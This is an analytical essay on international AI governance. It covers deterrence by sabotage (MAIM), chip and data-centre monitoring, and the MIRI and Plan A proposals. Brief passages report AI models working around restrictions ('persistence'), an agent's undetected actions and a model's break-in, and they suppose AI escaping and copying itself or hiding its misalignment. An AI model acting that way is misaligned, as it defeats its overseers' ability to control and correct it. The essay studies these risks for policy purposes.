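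Other harms continue after someone has found the fault. An agency can secure its records after a leak, but outsiders still know what they read. Anyone who has copied a model's weights keeps the copy when the developer withdraws the original. A pathogen keeps spreading after the laboratory that made it has closed. If an AI escapes its operators' control and copies itself to other computers, switching off the original does not stop the copies. A state that gained a decisive military advantage from superintelligence would have little reason to give it up once other states noticed.

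Hendrycks and colleagues argue that humanity may have only one chance to keep control of an intelligence explosion, because people who lost control could not go back to a safer arrangement. Developers also can't test the later stages at full scale without risking the disaster they want to study, so they face two problems that air-crash investigators have not.

Reacting to mild incidents can still help prevent irreversible harms if those incidents give warning of them. The 2026 cases may have given such a warning. Fortune reports that Anthropic traced most of the behaviour in its October disclosures to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company is changing its training to make this less likely. Finding the behaviour early is useful because a much more capable system that behaved the same way could do far more damage. But governments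 cannot count on a mild case coming first, or on developers fixing the cause before they build the stronger system.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A government that fears irreversible harm may want to stop a rival's project before it succeeds. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed in March 2025. Under MAIM, states deter one another from bidding for AI dominance by threatening to disable any project that attempts it. They react to the project instead of waiting for an accident.

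Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that is behind in AI has a strong reason to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project. If the rival builds superintelligence and controls it, the rival could dominate everyone else. If the rival loses control of it, everyone is in danger. The rival can foresee sabotage, so it has less reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the result to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because an attack would bring a devastating reply. They say that the superpowers are already in this position, and that this deterrence needs no long treaty negotiations.

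*Superintelligence Strategy* also opposes the "Manhattan Project" that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wants, because satellites could easily find such a facility and China would be unlikely to wait for the United States to finish. The paper rejects a voluntary moratorium as well, because without verification or the threat of force, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

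The possible attacks form a ladder, from least to most severe:

1. Espionage to find out what a rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage that makes a training run fail or perform badly.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against assets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states will probably not need physical attacks. They want states to get better at cyberattacks so that governments are less tempted to use missiles, and to build large data centres far from cities in case one uses them anyway.

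### What states must see, threaten and believe

Before it can respond, a state must know that a dangerous project exists, tell it apart from ordinary AI services and judge how close it is to success. It must do this before the rival builds superintelligence, because a later warning is useless.

The state must then be able to carry out its threat, so every large project, including its own, must stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained exposed to the other. They propose similar understandings against fortifying data centres.

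Finally, each side has to believe the other. The state that is ahead must expect an attack if it continues and expect to be left alone if it stops. Otherwise it gains nothing by stopping. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, meaning each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. They also want chips kept away from extremist groups and reckless governments, which might ignore the threat.

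A weakness in one condition can't be made up by strength in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has an 80% chance of seeing a project in time, an 80% chance of then deciding to attack and an 80% chance of success if it does. The chance that it stops the project is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51, or about 51%.

This barely passes the 50% threshold in the simple cheating model. If the payoff for success increases from 5 to 9, with restraint still worth 3, the threshold rises to 75%, and each of the three chances must be about 91% to meet it.

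However, if sabotage cancels the cheat's advantage and also destroys expensive data centres, lowering the cheat's payoff from 1 to −3, the threshold becomes (9 − 3) / (9 + 3), or 50% again. A harsher threat can therefore make up for poorer intelligence, provided that the other side still believes it. Harsher threats are harder to believe because carrying them out is riskier for the attacker.

### Unclear red lines

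Critics object that nobody knows exactly what would trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is a single, unmistakable event, whereas AI improves gradually. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about fully autonomous AI research, which they distinguish from research that AI merely assists. But by mid-2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, while people still chose most of the research problems. If people choose slightly fewer of those problems each month, there may be no particular day on which assisted research becomes autonomous.

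In response, the proposal calls for states to spell out the escalation ladder and use inspections to separate dangerous projects from acceptable ones. The ladder only partly answers the objection, because it shows what a state might do to its rival but not what the rival must do to provoke a response. Hendrycks and colleagues call defining thresholds a "wicked" problem, meaning that it is open-ended and needs constant adjustment. States could agree on triggers in advance, but that would require some of the negotiation that MAIM is supposed to avoid.

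### Hidden projects

A state might also hide its project or put it out of reach, for example by building a data centre underground and cutting it off from outside networks. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would also be hard to cool and expand. Spies and saboteurs could get at it during construction, and rivals could threaten something else that the owner values.

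This answer works well for buildings but less well for what goes on inside them. A satellite can find a data centre but can't show whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to design the next model. A new training method could also speed up a project without adding any chips. The incidents of 2026 give some reason to doubt that outsiders would notice such work. OpenAI needed up to 54 days to notice what its own agent had done, and Anthropic's first search missed a break-in by its own model. A whole research programme is much easier to spot than one agent's actions, but foreign spies also have far less access than the developer.

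The United States and China may not be able to monitor each other's AI projects equally well. If Chinese spies have penetrated American laboratories as thoroughly as Harris and Harris believe, and the United States knows less about Chinese ones, China can deter the United States more reliably than the reverse. Better security would make the problem worse, because the measures that stop Beijing from stealing a model also stop it from checking that the model is harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to protect their weights from terrorists and other rogue actors, but protection good enough to keep out a superpower could weaken the deterrence they describe.

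### Escalation

Sabotage could also start a war. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate if attacked, but under MAIM it threatens to strike first, while its rival is still developing AI. That rival may have nuclear weapons and may see the sabotage as an act of war. A leader who expects to be attacked may also rush to finish the project or strike before the other side does.

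Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable, which gives covert sabotage some cover. But this unpredictability also means that a laboratory could mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage, and its government might retaliate for an attack that never happened. If sabotage stays hidden, it delays the project, but nobody learns that such projects get attacked.

The proposed answers are to start low on the escalation ladder, make its steps clear in advance, keep data centres away from people and use inspections to avoid mistakes. These measures would reduce the danger, but they conflict with one another. Mild attacks are less likely to cause a war, but critics doubt that a cyberattack could disable anything for more than days or weeks, especially when a country's computing is spread over dozens of sites. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to attack repeatedly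 or move to more severe attacks.

The nuclear history is less encouraging than the comparison suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and both built the bomb. Governments may be just as reluctant to attack data centres, particularly if they are unsure that superintelligence is near, so leaders who expected this reluctance would keep building.

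### Why this deterrence needs transparency

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that spying alone may be too unreliable. They want states to use the threat of sabotage as leverage to demand inspections, on the model of the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let unarmed foreign aircraft fly over their territory to show that they were not hiding military deployments. A state that lets others look is less likely to have a harmless data centre attacked by mistake. The proposal combines four tools:

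| | Each state acts alone | States act together |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding out what a rival is doing** | Espionage | Verification |
| **Stopping a dangerous project** | Sabotage | A joint off-switch |

The tools in the left-hand column need no agreement and fit national development, while those in the right-hand column belong to advance monitoring. Hendrycks and colleagues start with the left-hand column because they think the superpowers are already in that position, and argue that moving to the right-hand column would make the standoff more stable. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They think states that want the benefits of more capable AI will have a reason to accept verification, since it lowers the risk of sabotage.

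A human inspector who checks a laboratory's code may learn how to copy it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest sending an AI instead, which would examine the code on site and report only whether the laboratory was building a dangerous model. They call this speculative but increasingly plausible. Both countries would have to trust the AI, and neither would want the other to have built it alone.

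## How the world's AI computing power could be monitored

Most proposals for advance monitoring start by locating the world's AI chips, because chips are harder to copy and hide than code. They are physical objects that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a developer needs thousands of them to train a leading model.

The two most detailed proposals are Plan A and the MIRI agreement. Plan A would let AI development continue at an agreed pace, in data centres that the United States and China could both inspect. The MIRI agreement, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is stricter. It would ban all large training runs, possibly for decades, while letting people go on using today's AI. Under both proposals, governments would take much the same steps. They would control the supply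 of new chips, locate the existing ones, bring them into inspected sites and check what they are doing there.

### Why chips are easier to follow than code

Few companies can make leading AI chips. Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China design them, and a handful of manufacturers, including TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China, produce them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

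Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much land and electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 was about 1.9 gigawatts, enough to power roughly 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports and satellite images, then estimates their size from the images, building permits and company disclosures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared such images with companies' announcements and found enough mismatches to conclude that announcements and permits are unreliable on their own.

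Outside estimates of computing power are imprecise. They are usually given in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), a running log of corrections, records that the estimate for one Chinese data centre fell from 123,000 to 108,000 H100e over two days in December. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* treats China's total as an open question and approaches it in two ways, by counting every chip China could have obtained and by working backwards from the computing power its models need.

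Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the world's stock of AI chips from chipmakers' revenue, prices and statements to investors. Most of its figures could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. The figures are accurate enough for studying trends, but not for proving that inspectors had found 98.5% of all chips, which would require a total accurate to well within 1.5%. Governments would need the chipmakers' own order books for that.

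### Controlling new supply

Under Plan A, the United States and China would tell chipmakers to sell only to licensed customers, and both would send inspectors to the factories. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that factories, their customers and the data centres that house the chips would register with their governments and accept inspections, and that customers would need permission to resell chips. Scott Alexander compares this to the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which burden factories and pharmacies but don't affect most other people.

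He adds that governments already regulate chips more closely than most people realise. In January 2026, as part of a policy that allowed some chip sales to China, the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to check their customers' identities and physical security, and to send chips to an outside laboratory to confirm their performance.

The United States and China could not do all of this alone. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and bargaining power. They would want something in return for cooperating, such as security guarantees or access to technology.

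Monitoring new chips is very important because the stock is growing so fast. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, reports growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. If that continues, today's chips will make up about 30% of the world's computing power in a year and 9% in two. Scher and colleagues argue that tracking only new chips while the old ones wear out would still not be enough, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. A hidden data centre with 300,000 chips can train the same model however many chips exist elsewhere.

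### Finding the chips that already exist

Each country would declare its chips, and the other would check. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, since each side would assume the other was hiding chips. They would combine sales records and compulsory reporting with electricity monitoring, intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand access to a suspicious site.

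Plan A's supporters expect this kind of search to find 98.5% of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, this is because most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators could trace most of the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, estimated in an interview that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

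The plan's supplement on hidden projects also forecasts how much computing power China could conceal. According to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of open research questions, China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The 98.5% figure is close to the pessimistic end of that range. The forecast assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that both the diversion and the American enforcement are competent. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that many of its team members had different intuitions about hidden projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

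Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought into China computing power equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips (H100e), with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. Epoch based the estimate on court cases and press reports about chips leaving legal supply chains, which suggested about 530,000 H100e after an allowance for undetected cases, and on evidence about dealers inside China, which suggested about 700,000. In one reported case, a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites.

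Sales records would not get investigators to 98.5%, because a chipmaker may know who first bought a chip but not who bought it last. Inspectors might still find chips smuggled past American customs, since these use as much electricity as legal ones. China could also declare them under a deal, particularly if the deal included an amnesty for smuggling. The evidence suggests that investigators can reach 98.5% only if China cooperates or the United States can check sites inside China.

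### Bringing the chips into inspected sites

Once both countries were satisfied with the count, Plan A would have them move the chips to licensed data centres, which it calls "whitesites". Each country could send inspectors to the other's whitesites to install monitoring equipment and check it for tampering. Inspectors at the factories would confirm that new chips also went to whitesites. The sites would need strong defences against cyberattack and, eventually, software that let either country halt the chips. Kokotajlo puts the initial cost of the monitoring hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars, and thinks it would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

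The MIRI agreement would ban anyone from keeping the equivalent of more than 16 H100 chips in one place outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no one outside the AI industry. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored facilities. Inspections could become less frequent as engineers developed tamper-resistant controls for the chips.

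Both countries would have to trust those controls. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues", alleging that the company's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). A monitoring agreement would rely on similar functions. A device that engineers from both countries had designed and taken apart would be easier to accept than one built into an American chip.

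### Location, quantity and purpose

Inspectors who know where a chip is still can't tell how much it computes, and even measuring its computation wouldn't tell them whether it is training a stronger model.

Location is the easiest to check. Inspectors can count the chips in a building and compare them with the factory's records. They can then work out the most that a site could have computed:

operations = number of chips × operations per chip per day × days.

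Epoch AI calculates that 27 million H100e running for 100 days would perform about 3 × 10^29 operations, or roughly 1.1 × 10^20 per H100e per day. A data centre with 100,000 H100e could therefore perform about 3.3 × 10^26 operations in 30 days.

That total does not show how the site divided its work between training models and running finished ones for customers (inference). One policy Kokotajlo recommends is a compute budget, under which a company might use 80% of its compute for customers and 20% for research. In the example, the 20% would be about 6.7 × 10^25 operations a month, 67 times the largest training run that the MIRI agreement would allow. A company could keep to its budget and still train a powerful model, and if it broke the budget, the building might look the same from outside.

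Inspectors need some information about what happens inside a data centre to tell whether it is training models or running them (inference). The AI Futures Project wants engineers to develop an "inference-only retrofit", equipment that would let an existing data centre run models but not train them. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas a much smaller group can answer a customer's question. Limiting the connections between groups of chips could therefore prevent large training runs with little effect on customers.

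Inspectors need more detail if an agreement allows some training. Under Plan A, developers would publish basic facts about each training run, such as its size, and someone would have to be able to prove that the data centre was running the declared code. War on the Rocks describes two levels of checking. An agreement could first require data centres to hand over logs of their chip use. Later, the hardware might use cryptography to confirm what it had done without revealing secret details of the training.

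The line between training and inference has also blurred. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt many problems and learn from the results, so much of training consists of running a model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement relies on AI development continuing to need large training runs, and that newer reasoning models are an early sign that this is changing. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) also accepts that benign uses of AI are hard to tell apart from dangerous ones.

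### The MIRI agreement's compute limits

The MIRI agreement sorts training runs by the total number of calculations they use:

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |

The ban would cover models well below today's best. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Existing models could stay in use. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous and because better methods will get more out of the same number of operations. They also want governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, an agreement would have to control who could run it as well as who could train one, which would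 be much more invasive.

The limit on unmonitored chips supports these thresholds by making violations slow. At the rate above, 16 H100s perform about 1.8 × 10^21 operations a day. Someone with a legal cluster of this size could reach the lower threshold of 10^22 in just under six days and then exceed it without approval, and only the law would stop them. Reaching the upper threshold of 10^24 would take about 18 months of continuous running, and longer with the inefficiencies of a real training run.

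### How many chips could go missing

The number of chips in the missing 1.5% depends on the total, and Alexander describes the 98.5% both as a share of all existing chips and as a share of China's. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running. Its smuggling estimate implies about 2 million in China. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about ten models would have used more than 10^26 operations by 2026, so 10^26 is a reasonable, if low, benchmark for a frontier training run today.

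| Total stock | Total (H100e) | Missing 1.5% (H100e) | Time for the missing chips to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, end of 2025 | 2 million | 30,000 | 30 days |
| World, running at the end of 2025 | 16 million | 240,000 | 4 days |
| World, sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million | 300,000 | 3 days |
| World, end of 2026, if growth continues | 66 million | 1 million | 1 day |

These times assume that the chips are in one place and work together efficiently, so a real run would take longer. Even so, 300,000 H100e would be enough for a serious AI laboratory. It is half of what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025 and not far below the 386,000 that OpenAI had a year earlier. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the number of processors used to train GPT-4 at about 25,000. With 300,000 H100e, a government could take less than an hour to train a model that the MIRI agreement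 bans.

The computing power a hidden project could have also grows the longer governments wait to make a deal. The AI Futures Project's median estimate for such a project is 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance of detection. That is five times the 300,000 in the table, because in its scenario the deal starts when the world has far more chips.

Plan A's supporters claim that a project using the missing chips would need more than ten years to go through an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. They don't claim that the chips would be too few to train a good model. How long the project would take depends on how much research slows down with less compute. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that ten times less compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% range from 3.5 to 8.

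If the same rule holds for larger cuts, a hidden project with 1.5% of the world's compute, about 67 times less than the total, would move about 26 times more slowly. An intelligence explosion that would take six months with all the world's chips would take the hidden project roughly 13 years.

But no laboratory has all the world's chips. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, nearly six times the hidden project's 300,000. By the same rule, the hidden project would be only about four times slower than OpenAI, so if OpenAI could complete an intelligence explosion in a year, the hidden project could do it in four. The claim that it would take more than a decade is therefore plausible if an intelligence explosion needs a large part of the world's compute, but too optimistic if one leading company could manage it alone.

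Epoch AI puts the typical life of AI chips at three to six years, so a hidden project lasting more than a decade would also have to replace its whole stock in secret at least once. Rivals would keep looking for it, with better tools each year. According to a passage that a reader quotes on the AI Futures Project's blog, the scenario puts a hidden project's chance of success below 10%.

In the simple cheating model, odds like these would deter a government unless it valued succeeding undetected many times more than restraint. The reader who quotes the passage adds that even a failed project might benefit China, because the deal would have slowed the United States in the meantime. But the deal would also slow China's declared laboratories.

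### Which methods are ready

The most recent joint work by Chinese and Western researchers is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026. Shih and colleagues turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check, then discuss three complementary approaches to verification. These are, roughly, oversight-based (people inspect the work), proof-based (mathematical proofs show what a computer did) and infrastructure-based (the hardware reports its own activity). They conclude that the methods vary in maturity and that workable arrangements will need more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

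Putting dates on individual methods is harder. Alexander, who has recommended grants to organisations building the technology, says the equipment for monitoring data centres could be ready in one to two years. Friedman is less hopeful, and cites the AI Futures Project's own assessment. It concedes that many essential systems do not exist yet and that core work on physical inspections, reliable reporting and large-scale monitoring has either not begun or is behind schedule. On the available evidence, the methods sort roughly as follows:

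| What inspectors want to know | Method | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a large data centre exists | Satellite images, permits and power use | In use now | Few |
| Where chips have gone | Sales records and registration | Partly in use, with large gaps | Customers and suppliers |
| Whether the declared chips are present | Visits and counts | Possible now, but the two countries have no arrangement for it | Site layout and hardware |
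| Whether a site is training large models | Monitoring devices and inference-only equipment | One to two years if work goes well | Patterns of use and some technical details |
| What a site is training | Proof of the code, or an audit that protects privacy | Probably longer | Training methods, data and military uses |

The methods that governments could use today provide the least important information. For example, satellites can confirm that a data centre exists, but this is rarely in dispute. The checks that would show whether a rival is building a stronger model are the least developed, and they bring inspectors closest to the rival's secrets. Engineers are trying to design equipment that reports only whether a site is complying. Until it works, governments have to choose between admitting inspectors who may learn too much and accepting weaker checks.

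Plan A's supporters call the deal "trustless", meaning that it would work even if each side were trying to cheat. Friedman replies that the parties would still have to trust the initial declaration of chips, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. Each would also have to believe that the other wasn't using inspections to spy. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information, but consider the risk worth taking. If the countries designed the devices together, each could test them for itself and might not need to trust them as much, but this would do less to prevent spying.

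These methods take time to develop, which is a problem because AI is advancing quickly. At the pace that Anthropic reports, models could handle tasks 64 times as long after two years. If governments start building monitoring equipment only when they want a deal, AI may be much more capable by the time the equipment works. Starting earlier would not commit the US or China to using it. Some developers appear to favor an early start. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI companies asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing AI development.

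### Better algorithms

Chip monitoring works only while powerful AI needs a lot of chips. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the number of operations needed for a given level of capability has fallen by about three times a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and would drop out of the monitored range. To keep the same protection, governments would have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips from 16 to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than a single H100 after three.

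Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could weaken an agreement before anyone could adjust it.

The MIRI agreement would restrict research into better algorithms for this reason. Plan A would slow that research too, but would let AI improve mainly through more chips at inspected sites. The AI Futures Project argues that a hidden project can learn an algorithm from others but cannot copy their chips. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one critic replied that researchers would probably still find and publish a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another reader thought this unlikely, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. The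 AI Futures Project wants researchers to study that dependence, and would switch to limiting total compute if the dependence proves weak.

### Small and scattered hardware

Someone might try to link many small computers instead of building a data centre. At present this works poorly, because training chips need fast connections and a lot of memory. Alexander reports that the largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips in different places. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. Even a powerful government could not use that many devices in secret.

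This protection would weaken if people owned far more computers or if training became more efficient. Plan A proposes acting if consumer hardware production looks likely to reach about twice its current level. Governments could then limit the total amount of hardware through tradable permits, or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop. But the threshold is based on today's algorithms, and a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency could make it too high well before production doubled.

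### Military sites

Armies and intelligence agencies own AI chips too, and they are the least likely to let a rival's inspectors in. The US government approved a secret $9 billion package in May 2026 to buy chips and infrastructure for agencies such as the NSA and the CIA, according to OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026). At Alexander's figure of $40,000 per H100, that sum would buy 225,000 chips, or about 1.1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The true figure could be lower, because some of the money will go on buildings and power, or higher, because newer chips offer more computing power for the price. Either way, a single classified programme could hold nearly as much compute as is expected to go missing worldwide under Plan A.

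Inspectors could monitor military computing power partly through the chip factories. Most military chips come from the same production lines as civilian ones, so inspectors could learn how many had gone to the armed forces without entering a base. Each country could then have a fixed allowance of military chips. Its rival would know how many chips were allowed but not how they were used, so the allowance would have to be small enough for their use not to matter. The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests because checking for them would have needed intrusive inspections, and a first agreement on AI might leave out military sites for the same reason. That exemption would be far more dangerous, because a laboratory on a military base could build the superintelligence the agreement is meant to delay.

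### Research that needs few chips

Some AI research takes place on paper or in small experiments. A team looking for an entirely new approach might use almost no compute until it succeeded. Scher and colleagues regard this as a serious gap in monitoring, since other approaches to AI might need far fewer chips than today's do.

They propose monitoring people as well as hardware. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so governments could keep track of many of them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work. The AI Futures Project also hopes for reliable lie detectors, which would let each side question the other's officials and scientists, though it recognises that governments could abuse the technology. These methods might expose a large secret programme, because someone in it would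 probably talk. They are much less likely to expose five people with a good idea, and counting chips would not reveal such a small group either.

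## Open research and agreed limits on capability

Monitoring can show a government what its rival is doing, but the agreement must also define what is allowed, so that inspectors who find a data centre training a new model can tell whether it is breaking the rules. A leader who gives up the chance to build superintelligence first will also ask how long the restraint will last and what his country will gain in the meantime. If he doesn't get a good answer, his reasons to leave the agreement will grow every year.

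In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an international organisation that could slow frontier AI development so that safety research can keep up. They gave a reason to slow down but did not say where to stop or what to do next. MIRI and the AI Futures Project have given very different answers to those questions.

### The MIRI agreement: halt first

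MIRI's researchers put the halt first because they think developers are not on track to solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence. A modern AI's behaviour emerges from automated training and isn't written line by line by programmers, so when an AI acts badly there is no faulty line of code to correct.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a MIRI text with the same main training limits, puts this into legal language. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence. Inspectors would have to show only the size of a training run, not its developer's intent.

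The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and any further training of an existing model that takes more than 10^23, a fortieth of what DeepSeek-R1 took in total. Companies would have much less room to improve the models they already sell. For permitted runs above 10^22, a developer would give its training code to a new International Superintelligence Agency. The agency could inspect the data, ask for copies of the model during training and pause a run that looked dangerous. If the agency neither replied nor asked for more time within 30 days, the run could go ahead. The agency's 15-member council could also make exceptions, by a two-thirds vote, for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

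MIRI's draft agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, including model design, training algorithms and ways of choosing or generating data. It would not restrict work on better prompts, which leave the trained model unchanged. In an emergency, the agency's director could immediately change the boundaries of restricted research or the training limits, but the changes would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved them. These powers would let the agency respond quickly to a discovery, but governments would have to tell scientists what they may not study.

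The halt would mainly offer a country survival. The country could also keep using today's AI and, unlike non-members, could own large numbers of AI chips under supervision. That is plenty for a government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone, but one that doubts the danger would be giving up years of growth for very little, with no fixed end date. MIRI recognises that some governments might prefer smaller steps that would let them stop later. It advises against this because it thinks the situation is already out of control and may not become clearer in time.

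### Plan A: rise, pause and continue

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal. Plan A delays it by about ten years, and AI keeps improving for part of that time. The timetable below combines the account in Astral Codex Ten with the one Daniel Kokotajlo gives in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

| Period | AI capability | What people do |
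|---|---|---|
| Late 2020s | AI is close to automating AI research | The United States and China make a deal and begin inspections |
| Early 2030s | Capability rises under a shared ceiling | Existing companies train and sell models, and both governments raise the ceiling together |
| Mid-2030s | Capability pauses near the level of top human experts | Developers use these systems for alignment research and much else |
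| Around 2040 | Superintelligence follows if alignment is solved | Governments first give aligned AI control of a few critical systems, such as nuclear weapons |

The two countries would raise the ceiling at the same time and rate, so neither could gain a lead while following the rules. Growth in the wider economy could still upset the balance. Alexander gives the example of an American economy growing by 150% a year beside a Chinese one growing by 100%. After ten years, the American economy would have grown about nine times as much, since (2.5 / 2)^10 is about 9.3. Plan A's scenario therefore uses tradable permits for compute to cap economic growth at one doubling a year.

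The pause comes when AI reaches the level of top experts, because systems at that level would be useful researchers but still fairly similar to today's AI. Alexander hopes alignment techniques that mostly work now would still mostly work on them. Plan A relies on secure data centres to contain the systems in case those techniques fail.

Developers would then put the systems to work on alignment. Kokotajlo thinks that a few months would not be enough to solve it, and that human researchers alone would probably fail even with a decade. But he finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could succeed in a few years. They would do 100 billion researcher-years of thinking every year, but alignment research would not speed up in proportion, because some experiments take time however fast the researchers think, and people would have to check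 the results. Kokotajlo also warns that a misaligned AI might hide its failures until it no longer needed to. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A.

The dates are flexible. Alexander describes a pause of about ten years, although the scenario leaves only about five years between the mid-2030s and 2040. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely. Alexander says the scenario moves to superintelligence soon after 2040 mainly for the sake of the story, and that if aligned AI asked for time until 2100, people should agree.

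### What countries would get while they wait

Plan A would give its members benefits beyond survival. AI companies would sell the new models worldwide. Countries outside the original deal that followed the rules would get data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of future wealth from AI, although they would have little say in making the rules. China would get an enforced tie in a race it is losing. In return for giving up its lead, the United States would avoid a dangerous race and be able to see what China was doing.

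American citizens would receive a dividend tied to the growth of compute. In the scenario, it starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Many people would need it, because only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37. These figures assume the economy grows by about 85% in a year in the early 2030s, far faster than any large economy has ever grown. Slower growth would mean a smaller dividend, but countries would still have something to lose by leaving. Deciding who divides the money is a separate problem.

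### Why Plan A doesn't wait longer

Alexander's main worry about a longer delay is that the deal would collapse. The American and Russian agreements on long-range nuclear weapons lasted for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, by his count, barely lasted two years. A deal that achieved nothing for fifty years would probably collapse, and the race would resume.

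Cheating also gets easier with time. The AI Futures Project thinks a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the declared projects should finish before then. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving, and once a university laboratory's equipment could train a dangerous AI, inspectors could not find every possible site. Alexander adds that AI might help prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so continued delay would eventually do more harm than good.

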